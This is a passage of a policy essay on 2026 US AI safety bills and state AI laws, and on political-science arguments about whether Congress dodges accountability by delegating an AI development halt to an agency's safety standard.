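Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, stated the purpose of their bill openly when they announced it on 3 September. The headline from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also included a promise to "temporarily pause" advanced AI.

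Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence is permanent. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty".

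The pause would cover other advanced AI and last until a new cabinet-level department is running and has written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill therefore begins as an open pause and becomes something like a safety requirement. As with the sample clause, the halt would last longer if officials delayed. But the president would choose the department's head, so a president who disliked the pause could end it by having the department quickly issue lenient rules.

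This is nearly the reverse of what Fiorina's theory describes. Legislators would order the painful part, the halt, in their own names and leave officials to decide that development could resume. If a disaster followed, the officials would be the ones who had said it was safe. That arrangement makes sense for politicians who expect more credit than blame for stopping AI and worry more about being responsible for restarting it.

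A strict reading of "match or exceed" in the bill's definitions might cover models that people already use. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions, Roll Call reported. Some existing models might have those too. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But if the department read the ban broadly and ordered popular products off the market, their users would complain to Congress, as saccharin users did.

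Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. But Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules.

The bill also failed to win over some likely supporters. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". A week earlier, the Alliance had signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). The signatories, who ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wanted the government to set mandatory, enforceable safety standards and require independent audits, but did not ask for a pause.

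That is some evidence that a standard can attract a wider coalition. But the letter did not specify how strict the standards should be, and a group can sincerely want strict rules without wanting development to stop. Steinhauser may have objected to the halt itself, not to how openly the bill proposed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of the bipartisan bills comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, published in June, would have overridden for three years state laws regulating the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Many safety advocates disliked this. The revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, overrides less. Nat Purser of AVERI, a policy group, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement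 carried by Capitol Releases. The bill had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors when Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026).

Most of the bill concerns disclosure. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, hire an auditor each year and report serious incidents. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to keep a licensed outside organisation to judge whether they were controlling the risk well enough.

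The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "well enough" leniently compared with what METR was looking for in Anthropic's report. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The developer does not have to rule out any risk, so one that expected its model to cure diseases could accept a fair amount of danger and still pass. If the outside organisation found the precautions inadequate, the developer would not automatically have to take the model off the market or stop training it.

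The power to stop work is in section 8. The commerce secretary could suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before it takes effect.
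- A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully is a crime.

An order would also cover models the developer made by modifying the suspended model or trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the suspension by renaming its product.

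To use this power to halt the whole industry for five years, as in the sample pause, a secretary would need a provisional order against each developer and then at least 20 final orders or renewals, with a new finding each time. A sympathetic secretary might try. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of, for example, more than 50 deaths in a single incident, so the secretary could argue that a model presents such a risk today even if the deaths are years away. But the Supreme Court wants clear authorisation from Congress for decisions this large, and an emergency section full of expiry dates does not look like authorisation for a five-year halt.

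The larger difference from a safety requirement is that section 8 makes the secretary prove a model dangerous, whereas the sample clause makes the developer prove it safe. If, as Cotra argued, nobody can yet measure the risk, neither could do so. The developer would then fail to meet the sample clause, but under section 8 the secretary would find the emergency power hard to use, at least until something had already gone wrong.

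Two other provisions narrow the power. The Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new Commerce Department official could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a developer who learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computation could fall outside the law.

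This bill has deadlines, hearings, court review and reports to Congress on every order. Epstein and O'Halloran counted constraints of this kind as signs that legislators care what an agency does. Members who only wanted somebody to blame would not need to constrain the secretary so carefully. But the constraints protect AI companies, and Republicans may have insisted on them for that reason.

In August another House Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September no AI safety bill seemed to have enough support to advance, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In November Trahan proposed revisions that included corrective orders. An official might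 be more willing to order a developer to correct a fault than to suspend a model. A corrective order would halt development only if nobody yet knew how to correct the fault and the developer had to stop in the meantime.

### Emergency switches and powers to block

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act against a model that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Its name is blunt, but the bill is easier to support because passing it would not immediately stop anything.

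Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer took a similar approach in the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency powers. Jacobs' office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* on 19 November 2026. An outline lets members support a bill before settling the clauses that would determine whether it could halt anything.

All such emergency powers depend on someone seeing the emergency coming. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* made this objection to the federal proposals and to recommendations that California published in the same week. A legislator who votes for an emergency power gets credit for preparing and leaves an official to decide, perhaps within hours, whether the danger is real. If the official waits too long, the blame falls on the official. These proposals fit the blame theory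 best of all those so far, though an emergency is also when a legislature is least able to decide for itself.

The Senate's main effort came from its Republican leader, John Thune, with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators were still arguing over how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

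Republican leaders were willing to negotiate over the power to block a release, which could cost a company billions of dollars. In the same week the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because America would lose its edge to China. The contrast suggests that what a measure is called may affect its support. But Johnson also said the companies could regulate themselves and did not need the government to slow them down, which rules out a demanding standard as well as a pause. The two measures also differ in substance, since a law against releasing an unsafe model is milder than a law against training one.

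Thune told reporters it was unclear whether the draft would get any traction, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not see a solution that would get a vote. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone. At the end of September, as Trump and the AI companies signed their voluntary accord, Cruz blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. The accord gave him an answer to anyone who said Washington was doing nothing. But he had spent part of 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI, so dislike of regulation explains his decision at least as well as fear of blame.

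Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced their bill a year earlier. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to start testing the most advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, but a worrying result would not by itself block the release. Hawley said in September that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that the bill would "put a little more process around it". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that both senators were pressing their leaders for a vote.

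In June the House Science Committee approved an even milder measure, Obernolte's bill to write the existing federal AI standards office into law, Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It was one of the few measures to get through a committee.

### The president read the small print

Technical language does not seem to hide a halt from its opponents, who would otherwise be expected to object to pauses but overlook licensing. Trump's executive order of 2 June on AI cybersecurity expressly rejected mandatory licensing and preclearance, meaning government approval before release, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The order also cut the period in which the government could examine certain new models before release from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30.

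A safety requirement is a form of licensing, which Trump had ruled out three months before Sanders and Casar announced their ban. In September Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. While the president holds that view, a bill's wording can matter only if it helps override a veto.

Republicans in Congress may also be avoiding blame from Trump rather than from the general public. A Republican who votes for any serious limit on AI risks an attack from the president and a well-funded opponent in the next primary. Delegation offers little protection from either, because the president and the industry know what each bill would do.

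### What the states have passed

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws lets a state refuse a developer permission to train a model.

Two of the three legislatures had passed stronger bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, the bill that later led the industry to spend money against Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislative leaders agreed to drop the prohibition and rewrite the Act to resemble California's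 newer, milder law.

These two bills are the best American evidence that legislatures can pass a safety condition on AI. They also show how lenient a condition legislators had in mind. The developer would have been the first to judge whether its model's risk was unreasonable, and the state would mostly have acted afterwards, by suing. Few members who voted for either bill can have expected it to stop the industry.

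The governors, who had to sign or veto the bills in their own names, were more cautious than the legislators, perhaps because they expected more of the blame if AI companies left. They also had their own views about what a good law would contain. Newsom, for example, objected to SB 1047 partly because it focused on the size of a model instead of how people would use it.

### Where legislators vote openly to stop something

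Open halts have fared much better when they target data center construction. In August 2025, the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data center applications after residents protested a proposed project. Several counties in Georgia also adopted temporary moratoria that year. Council members passed these measures by recorded vote and openly called them moratoria.

The payoff model predicts this. The people who would suffer from the noise, the demand for water and the new power lines live and vote in the district, while the company and most of its customers do not. Legislators therefore get more credit than blame, and have no reason to share the credit with an agency. Such a moratorium is also an ordinary tool of local planning. It is short and gives officials time to write zoning rules. The company can usually build somewhere else, so hardly anyone loses the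 use of AI.

A moratorium in Maine failed because some constituents stood to lose from it. In April 2026 the state's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on large data centers, which would have lasted until late 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project planned at a closed paper mill in Jay, where people were counting on the jobs. The moratorium was as open about its purpose as those in Missouri and Georgia, but it lacked an exemption like the one in California's nuclear law.

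Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to use the same local anger to restrain AI nationally. Their bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed a law to keep AI companies from releasing harmful products, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sanders's office called the moratorium "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, and Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the sponsors wanted to buy time for federal safeguards.

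This bill delegates almost nothing, because Congress would impose the halt and only Congress could end it, by passing another law. The bill has not passed, and the success of local moratoria is a poor guide to its chances. A national moratorium would reduce the national supply of computing, which stays almost unchanged when one county turns away a data center. Members from districts that want the construction jobs would also have to vote on the bill.

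### Europe's missing standards

The European Union passed its AI Act before the technical standards for it were ready. The Act took effect in August 2024, and most of its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were to begin on 2 August 2026. European standards bodies were to write detailed specifications before then, and a company that followed them could presume it was complying with the law.

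The standards bodies fell behind. Companies could still legally sell products without a standard if they met the duties in some other way, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept, and many asked for more time. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties start only once the standards or similar guidance were available, with final deadlines of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to make those deadlines the fixed starting dates.

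California's nuclear law blocks new reactors that lack a required approval, whereas the EU delayed its AI rules when standards were missing and let the technology continue. This is partly because the EU's law gave its duties a start date that politicians could move. Another reason is that employers and software firms across Europe were already using or selling AI products, while hardly anyone in California was waiting for a reactor.

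The comparison with a frontier AI halt is loose because Europe's high-risk rules mostly govern how people use AI, and the developers of general-purpose models have had separate, lighter duties since August 2025. Still, an unfinished standard may not quietly stop AI, because companies will probably ask for a later start date, and the European precedent suggests they may get it.

### Party, severity and blame

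The federal record seems at first to support the prediction that standards get further than pauses. Progressives have proposed the open pauses, while the bills for testing, audits and emergency orders have sponsors from both parties. Even the Senate's Republican leader has helped draft a power to block releases.

But every bill with a Republican sponsor would let frontier development continue unless an official found a specific danger, so none would produce a de facto halt on passage. The comparison is therefore between an open halt and measures that are not halts. Members who want AI development to continue under supervision would make the same choices even if voters never blamed anyone.

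Party control also explains a good deal. Members of the minority party seldom pass bills, especially ones the president opposes. Introducing a bill can still be worthwhile, because the sponsor gets credit for taking a position and never has to answer for the results. The Sanders–Casar bill's existence is therefore weak evidence that its supporters would vote for it if it might become law.

The standards bills have also had problems unrelated to a halt. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objects to overriding state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. Thom Tillis, a Republican, wants the industry to work out its own rules before Congress writes any of them into law. Members who agree that AI should be safe still have to agree on who tests it, which department is in charge and what happens to California's law. A one-sentence pause avoids most of those arguments,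 an advantage the blame theory leaves out.

Democrats will take control in January. If their leaders bring the FRONTIER Act to a vote and leave the Sanders–Casar bill in committee, party control will no longer explain why the two bills fared differently, though the gap in severity still could. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has already called for a pause, Newsweek reported. She also wants a joint congressional committee to oversee AI, like the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946, which would keep more of the responsibility inside Congress.

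A cleaner test would be to amend section 8 of the FRONTIER Act so that the developer had to prove its model safe, instead of the secretary having to prove it dangerous. The bill could then stop the industry, still without containing the word "pause". If the Republican sponsors stayed, the technical form would be making a possible halt acceptable to them, as the theory predicts. If they left, it would seem that they had supported the bill because it was not a halt.

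## What a halt by standard would cost in accountability

If a safety requirement stopped AI development after Congress had declined to stop it openly, the country would have a policy that few legislators had admitted choosing. Scholars have argued since the 1960s about how much voters lose when this happens.

### Voting on a rule and voting on a goal

The political scientist Theodore Lowi made an early version of the complaint in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). Lowi thought that when Congress passes statutes without clear standards, the real policy emerges later from bargaining among agencies, organised groups and a few interested legislators. He wanted the courts to strike down vague delegations again, as they had in 1935. John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar, made a similar argument in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Ely thought judges should mostly leave policy alone but protect the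 democratic process. He thought legislators damage that process when they leave hard decisions to others, because voters can't tell where their legislators stand.

Schoenbrod (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, explains how the damage happens. Under the Constitution, a fifth of the members present in either chamber can force a recorded vote. Suppose a bill limits factories to 10 pounds of sulphur emissions per ton of goods. Any member can propose changing the 10 to 5 or 20, and colleagues then have to choose between people who breathe the smoke and people who work at the factory. Local newspapers report how they voted. By the next election an incumbent has made many such choices and can't know which ones a challenger will use, so they have to think about constituents every time.

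Now suppose the bill tells an agency to protect the public from sulphur. It contains no number to amend, so nearly everyone can vote for it, as happened with the Clean Air Act. A challenger who searches the record learns only that the incumbent supports clean air. When the agency acts, the incumbent can privately help both the factory owner who finds the rule too strict and the parent who finds it too weak, since there is no public record of their calls. Schoenbrod compared legislators in this position to clergy, who voice their congregation's hopes, look after its members and lose their posts only over a scandal.

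A longer statute doesn't solve this. Schoenbrod writes in *Consent of the Governed* that the 1990 version of the Clean Air Act uses the phrase "the administrator shall", or a close variant, 940 times. Yet when the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its ozone limit in 2015, Democrats in Congress could still call it too weak and Republicans could call it too expensive. An AI safety law could likewise devote hundreds of pages to audits and hearings without any member having to say whether development should continue.

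### The vote to delegate and the elected president

Jerry Mashaw, a law professor at Yale, doubts that voters lose much. In passages Schoenbrod quotes at length, Mashaw points out that voters choose a representative for the next few years, when most of the questions will be new. A legislator's general leanings, such as pro-labour or pro-business, are a better guide to those questions than a vote on one bill whose wording the legislator didn't control. Voters don't read bills anyway, and Mashaw thinks the parts of the Clean Air Act that would surprise them most are in its technical details, which Congress did write.

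Mashaw also argues that agencies answer to voters through the president. A new president can change how agencies use a broad statute without waiting for Congress to rewrite it, so policy can follow the result of an election fairly quickly.

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine*, went further and denied that the Constitution contains any nondelegation doctrine. In their view, officials who act within a statute are using executive power, however much discretion the statute gives them. They also pointed out that the vote to delegate is public, so a voter who thinks Congress should have made the decision can look up who voted to delegate it and vote against them.

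Schoenbrod answers that voters rarely get to choose between a candidate who delegates and one who doesn't, and that most people care more about what a law does to them than about who fills in its details. Posner and Vermeule expect politicians to present their record favorably whether or not they delegate. Schoenbrod accepts that they may, but thinks this works better when the bad news comes from an agency.

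Schoenbrod agrees with Mashaw that voters don't read statutes, but he thinks they don't need to, because they hear about the fight over an amendment. He also thinks democracy should let voters punish a decision they disliked, as well as guess what a candidate will do next. The president is a poor substitute for a legislator because presidents don't have to sign agency rules, and voters also judge them on wars and the economy. But in a congressional district, a local grievance that moves 5% of voters from the incumbent to the challenger changes the margin by 10 points.

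Schoenbrod may underrate presidential elections. Douglas Ginsburg, a federal judge who shares many of his concerns, found this part of his argument unsatisfying. In *Delegation Running Riot*, Ginsburg recalled that Ronald Reagan made control of federal regulation one of the four parts of his 1980 economic platform and beat a sitting president. A halt to AI could become as big an issue. But Donald Trump cannot run again, so voters could respond to his appointees' decisions to grant or refuse certificates only by rewarding or punishing his party's next candidate.

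### How much accountability is there to lose?

Both sides make assumptions about voters that researchers can check. In December 2021, Nicholas Stephanopoulos, Edward Stiglitz and Christopher Warshaw filed a brief in *West Virginia v. EPA* as Scholars of Congressional Accountability, supporting neither party. They argued that forcing Congress to decide more questions itself would make its members only slightly more accountable.

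For voters to hold a member of Congress accountable for a vote, they have to know about the bill, know how the member voted, judge that vote on its merits and then let the judgement affect their own vote. The scholars found that voters often fail at each stage:

- In one older poll, only 12% of people could name any bill on which they remembered how their representative had voted in the past couple of years.
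- Across 36 of the most prominent bills from 2006 to 2018, an average of 41% of people were unsure how their representative had voted, and another 19% were wrong.
- In experiments covering 31 bills, Democrats and Republicans disagreed by about 25 percentage points when they judged the bills unaided, and by about 40 once they knew how each party had voted.
- Most major votes in Congress between 1973 and 2000 had no clear effect on members' later election results.

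Voters are especially likely to be wrong about how members voted when those members broke with their party. So if a few Republicans defied Trump to vote for an AI pause, many of their constituents would assume they had voted against it.

The scholars also answered the objection that voters could punish legislators for an open vote, even if they seldom do. They argued that voters could equally punish legislators for voting to delegate. If accountability requires only that voters be able to punish legislators, delegation leaves it intact, and if it requires that voters actually do so, there wasn't much accountability to begin with.

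The brief allows for exceptions, and a halt to AI would probably be one. Members who voted for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, did worse in the 2010 election, and members who voted to repeal it did worse in 2018. Stopping one of the country's richest industries would get at least as much attention as most of the bills the scholars examined. The election studies also cover only votes that members cast. If members avoid votes they think would ruin them, the studies will make open votes look safer than they are.

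The scholars' evidence is also a problem for the blame theory. If voters rarely punish anyone for a recorded vote, delegation takes little away from voters, but it also adds little to the protection legislators already have. The theory can still hold if legislators *believe* delegation protects them.

Local politicians, at least, seem to believe that avoiding a vote reduces blame. *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation* (Dynes and Fox, 2020) reports a survey of thousands of elected municipal officials in the United States about an imaginary councillor, Mr Jones, who faced re-election in three months. His council had to decide whether to turn a green space into shops. Some officials read that his constituents were split 51 to 49 over such questions, and others that they were split 80 to 20. Mr Jones could vote on the project or avoid the vote, either by sending it to a zoning commission or, in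 another version, by postponing it until after the election. The officials favoured delegation and delay more when the constituents were evenly split, because they expected the losing side to blame Mr Jones less if he avoided the vote. Many also reported using such tactics themselves.

### What a voter can infer from delegation

A voter who notices that a legislator has delegated may still wonder why. In Fox and Jordan's model, a politician deciding whether to delegate considers both the resulting policy and what voters will conclude from the decision.

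As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 legislators are faithful, meaning they want what informed voters would want, and the other 40 have an aim they would rather not admit. On a highly technical question, 80% of each group delegates. The faithful ones want an expert's judgement, and the others expect the agency to pursue their hidden aim. Of the 80 who delegate, 48 are faithful, which is still 60%, so voters learn nothing from the delegation about who is faithful. All 80 can plausibly claim they wanted expert advice.

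On a question that needs no expertise, perhaps only 10% of the 60 faithful legislators delegate, while 80% of the other 40 still do. Only 6 of the 38 delegators, or about 16%, are then faithful, so a voter has good reason to suspect a legislator who delegates. Delegating therefore hides a legislator's bad motive only when voters could believe the motive was good.

Voters can still gain from delegation. Suppose legislators who have to decide openly choose well 70% of the time. They lack expertise, but fear of exposure restrains even the unfaithful ones. If they may delegate, a faithful legislator picks an agency that chooses well 95% of the time, and an unfaithful one picks an agency that does so 40% of the time. If 60 of 100 legislators are faithful, delegation produces a good decision 73% of the time, so voters gain. If only 50 are faithful, the figure falls to 67.5%, and voters would do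 better if legislators had to decide for themselves. Fox and Jordan likewise concluded that restricting delegation sometimes benefits voters.

A safety requirement for AI combines two decisions. Whether a particular model is safe is a technical question. Whether the whole industry should stop until somebody can prove safety depends on how much risk the country will accept and what it would give up to reduce that risk. Legislators could make the second decision themselves, but if one clause covers both, they can cite the need for expertise as a reason to leave both to the agency.

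Ordinary contract and agency law offers a way to separate the two. Farina noted in *Deconstructing Nondelegation* that a person who acts for somebody else may usually appoint a helper for work that is impracticable to do in person, and used this to defend Congress's power to delegate. Testing AI models is certainly impracticable for the 535 members of Congress, but they can decide whether to halt development, as the sample pause does in one sentence.

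### Who would answer for each kind of halt

Under either route, voters could find somebody to question. The difference is in what that person could say in reply.

| | Open pause | Standard nobody can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Whom voters could question | The members who voted for it and the president who signed it | The agency's head, who can point to the statute, and the members, who can point to the agency |
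| Whom they could vote out | The same members and president | The same members, though on record only as supporting safety, and a president who can still run |
| Whom a developer could sue | The government, mostly on constitutional grounds | The agency, over its standard and over each refusal |
| Who could end the halt | Congress, by passing a new law | The agency, by easing the standard, or Congress |

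The election calendar would widen the difference. Suppose Congress passed the sample safety requirement in mid-2027. Training would stop at once, but members running in November 2028 could tell voters that the agency would soon publish its standard and that certificates would follow. If the agency published the standard that December and refused the first applicant in spring 2029, every House member and a third of the Senate would already have faced an election, and the president who signed the law would have left office. If Congress had instead passed an open pause on the same day, members would have faced the 2028 election with no agency decision pending.

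The White House would also be harder to hold responsible. If its officials privately pressed the agency to grant or refuse a certificate, the agency would still issue the decision under its own name.

### What the agency's procedures add

An open pause also has weaknesses as a form of accountability. Congress doesn't have to give reasons for a law, and courts normally uphold an economic regulation if they can imagine a rational basis for it. A member could vote for the pause because of a careful study, a film or a promise of support for another bill.

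Notice and comment would put the agency's reasons for its standard on record, and outside researchers could check them for mistakes. A developer that failed to meet the standard would learn what evidence was missing, and could ask a court to throw out a refusal that the agency couldn't justify. This scrutiny would last as long as the halt, whereas Congress could pass a five-year pause and not discuss it again until it expired.

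In *Delegating for Trust*, Stiglitz argues that expertise alone can't explain why Congress delegates, since Congress could have developed more of its own. He suggests that Congress may also value the requirement that agencies give reasons a court can check, which may make their decisions easier to trust. An agency may also be able to demand better evidence than Congress would. A company that needed votes from legislators with worried constituents might have to prove only enough to satisfy a nervous majority.

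But these procedures make officials answer for how they applied the law, not for the decision to have a halt. If a citizen commented that the country needed AI too much to stop, the agency could reply that Congress had told it to consider only safety. A judge would ask whether the agency's refusal was lawful and reasonable, which it might be even if most voters hated it. Comment periods also favour people with lawyers and data, who for frontier AI mostly work for the developers, and Lowi criticised delegation for giving organised interests this kind of advantage.

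### When legislators say they never meant to stop AI

A legislator could vote for the safety requirement and say openly, "This will probably stop development, and I think it should." Voters would know whom to praise or blame, even though an agency signed the refusals. Another legislator might sincerely but wrongly expect developers to pass, and voters could judge that as a mistake.

Accountability suffers most if legislators foresee the halt and deny it. Suppose the agency refuses every applicant, and its head says, correctly, that the statute required proof and nobody supplied any. The legislators say they voted for safety and never expected a halt, which is hard to disprove. The industry has stopped, yet no elected official has told voters that stopping was worth the drawbacks.

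Voters would also miss the argument they should have heard before the vote. Supporters of an open pause have to explain why the danger justifies losing new medicines or letting China catch up, and opponents have to explain why it doesn't. In a debate about a safety standard, both can agree that AI should be safe and skip that argument. People who would have opposed a halt don't learn that they needed to object. Those who wanted one lose too, because few members of Congress will have promised to defend it when users and investors start to complain.

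The denial would become less believable as evidence accumulated. A legislator who voted to require proof that no dangerous misalignment existed could plausibly claim to be surprised when Anthropic failed to provide it. That claim wouldn't be very plausible if the legislator had read METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report before voting.

If the bill's sponsors had assured colleagues that it would not stop AI, those assurances might also weaken the halt in court, where the agency would need to show that Congress had clearly authorised it. Developers would quote the assurances to argue that Congress had authorised the agency only to screen models.

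### Four repairs

Congress could recover some accountability by drafting the safety requirement differently, but courts probably can't make it do so. Nineteen states have a strong nondelegation doctrine, and their courts used it to strike down 22 statutes over a recent 20-year period. Yet according to the Scholars of Congressional Accountability, state legislatures write much the same kinds of statutes whether or not they face such a doctrine. Legislators would therefore have to accept the extra exposure to blame voluntarily.

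The most direct repair is to state the likely effect in the bill:

> Congress recognises that no developer may be able to meet this standard, and intends that training shall stop until one does.

A member who voted for this sentence could no longer claim to be surprised by a halt. Opponents could quote it in advertisements and try to amend it, so the bill would face the kind of floor fight that Schoenbrod wants. Some members who were counting on a lenient agency would withdraw their support. In return, the agency would have a much stronger answer to a developer who said that Congress never authorised a halt.

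Congress could also require itself to vote on the agency's final standard. In 1984 Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, proposed that expensive regulations should take effect only if both chambers approved them. Ginsburg called this his favourite solution and suggested applying it to rules that cost more than, say, $100 million. The president would also have to sign the approval. Nearly 200 laws once let a single chamber block an agency's decision, but the Supreme Court ruled such provisions unconstitutional in 1983.

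The details of such a vote can defeat its purpose. House Republicans have repeatedly passed a version called the REINS Act, and Schoenbrod, who helped design an earlier bill of this kind, thinks it was written to fail. Under the 2017 text, if Congress rejected a rule, the agency could not submit another on the same subject to that Congress, even one that a majority would have supported. All existing regulations would also have expired within ten years unless Congress approved them. No Democratic senator co-sponsored the bill in that Congress, so Republicans could say they wanted responsibility for regulations while knowing they were unlikely to have to take it.

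Another problem with the sample clause is that the statute itself imposes the ban, so a member who voted to approve the standard would be voting to let AI development restart under safe conditions, which is an easy vote to cast. If Congress rejected the standard, the ban would continue. Under the alternative wording, where nothing stops until a rule takes effect, approving a demanding standard would be a vote for the halt. To get the same result from the sample clause, Congress would have to see the standard and then vote on whether to keep the ban.

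A sunset date would force that vote. If the ban expired after, say, three years unless Congress renewed it, members who wanted it to continue would have to vote for it on the record, and either chamber or the president could end it by refusing to renew it. Lowi wanted a similar limit, of five to ten years, on statutes that create agencies. Without a sunset, legislators can keep the halt going by doing nothing, as California's have done with nuclear power.

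A sunset clause might help the first bill to pass, because people would lose less from a shorter halt. Renewing the law would be harder, because by then the losers would know who they are and would have had three years to organise. Companies that expected the law to expire might also wait it out instead of spending money on proving their models safe.

The mildest repair is to make the agency report on the halt. Every six months, it could publish how many applications it had received and refused, what evidence was missing, and its estimate of the halt's cost. If scholars are right about how little voters know about Congress, few voters would read these reports. But journalists and election challengers would, and a member could no longer say in the third year that certificates were coming soon. Legislators would find this repair the easiest to accept because reports alone would leave the original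 vote as vague as before.

### What the repairs cost in votes

Each of these repairs makes it easier for voters to connect the halt to their representatives, which removes some of the protection that delegation offered. In the payoff model, this could be enough to defeat a bill. In the earlier case where blame moderately exceeded credit and voters were forgiving, the standard passed with a payoff of 1.4. If an honest clause raises the legislator's share of the 14 units of blame from 40% to 60%, the payoff becomes 7 − 8.4 = −1.4, and the bill fails.

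But the honest clause could also restore credit. People who want AI stopped have little reason to thank a legislator who insists that the bill won't stop it. If admitting the halt raised the legislator's share of the credit from 70% to 90%, the payoff would be 9 − 8.4 = 0.6, and the bill would still pass, as it would with any share above 84%.

If voters already put nearly all the blame on legislators, as seems likely for a halt that makes the news, a repair removes very little protection. The bill then fails even without the repair. A repair removes the most protection when delegation hides the most from voters.
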